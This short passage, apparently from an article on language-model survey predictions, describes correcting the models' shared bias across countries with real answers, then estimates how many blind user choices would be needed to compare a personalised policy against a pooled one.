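Some real answers from people can correct part of the error. Zerhoudi used answers from seven countries to estimate the models' shared bias on each question, then subtracted that bias from the predictions for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement among the models also predicted well which comparisons were wrong, so researchers could ask people about those first.

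The most useful human data on a personalised policy would come from its own users, choosing between its answers and the pooled policy's without knowing which is which. About 400 independent choices would give a margin of error of five percentage points, enough to detect a substantial advantage. Detecting a two-point advantage would take about 2,400 choices.
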